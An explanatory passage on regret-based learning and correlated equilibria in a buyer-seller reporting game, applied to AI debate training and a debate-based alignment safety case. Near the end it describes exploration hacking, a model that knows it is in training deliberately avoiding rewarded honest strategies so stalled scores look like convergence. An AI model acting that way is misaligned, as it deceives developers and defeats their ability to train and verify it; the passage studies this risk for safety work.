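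### Learning by regret

Some learning rules do come with guarantees. A player's regret for not having used action b in place of action a is the average amount they would have gained by making that switch every time they played a. In symbols, after T rounds it is

R(a, b) = (1/T) × the sum of [u(b, oₜ) − u(a, oₜ)] over the rounds in which they played a,

where u is the player's payoff and oₜ is what the others did in round t. A simple rule is to switch more often to actions that one regrets not having used. If everyone's regrets shrink to zero, the overall pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

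Suppose a mediator randomly draws a combination of actions, using odds that everyone knows, and privately tells each player which action to take. The odds form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. If all of a game's correlated equilibria give the right outcome, the designer only needs players to learn from regret, not to reason backward or know what others want.

If the buyer and seller lie together in shoot-the-liar, neither can gain by being the only one to stop, so neither has any regret and they can go on lying forever.

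Suppose that in Chen and colleagues' game, when the good is high-quality and the reports conflict, the buyer always buys it instead of taking the coin toss. Whatever the buyer reports, the seller would then earn at least 5 more by reporting "high" than "low", so she learns to report "high". Once she does, the buyer earns 1 less each time he reports "low", so he learns to be honest too.

But this argument assumes that the buyer makes the right choice at the last step. Suppose instead that he plans to take the coin toss, and both parties report "low". The seller would lose 9 by reporting "high", so she doesn't regret her lie. The buyer doesn't regret his plan either, because he never has to carry it out. Regret-minimizing learners can therefore stay in the bad Nash equilibrium, as in Maskin's theorem. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so a game can implement a rule in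 this stronger sense only if the rule is Maskin monotonic, and "price equals value" is not.

Occasional experiments can solve this problem for the learners. If the seller sometimes reports "high" by accident, the buyer learns that he gets −2 on average from the coin toss and −1 from buying. Once he has learned to buy, the seller learns that reporting "high" benefits her. The punishments in a message game deter lies without being used, but players who learn from experience have to experience them often enough to know what they are.

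The theory is more encouraging for a zero-sum debate. If both debaters' average regret is small, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium, so the designer doesn't need backward induction. But these averages cover every version of the systems during training, while a developer normally uses the last version, whose strategy may still be cycling around the equilibrium. Regret also has to account for every argument a system could have made, and no training run can try more than a tiny share of them. Ordinary training of language models isn't guaranteed to reduce regret.

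### What a safety case has to add

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires a developer to show that training worked. It separates the claim that a system has become good at the debate game from the claim that a system good at the game is mostly honest. The complexity results support only the second claim. To support the first, a developer would need evidence that training came close enough to an equilibrium, and the sketch calls for guarantees that the system explored enough different strategies to find the better ones.

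Exploration is harder to guarantee if a system might resist it. A model that knows it is in training could deliberately avoid a strategy that training would reward, which researchers call exploration hacking. In the example, such a model could reduce its chance of trying the honest argument from one in 1,000 to almost nothing. Its scores would then stop improving, and a developer who looked only at the scores could mistake this for convergence.

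The sketch does not require perfect honesty. It assumes that the developer uses the system where a few errors are tolerable, and it relies on further training during deployment to keep the system from becoming less honest. Occasional failures to explore would then do limited harm, if they don't all affect the same kind of question. Guan and Hou point out that the sketch proposes fine-tuning an existing language model through debate but does not test this. Their own prover barely changed in training, so it provides no evidence about whether a system that had learned to play well would also be honest.
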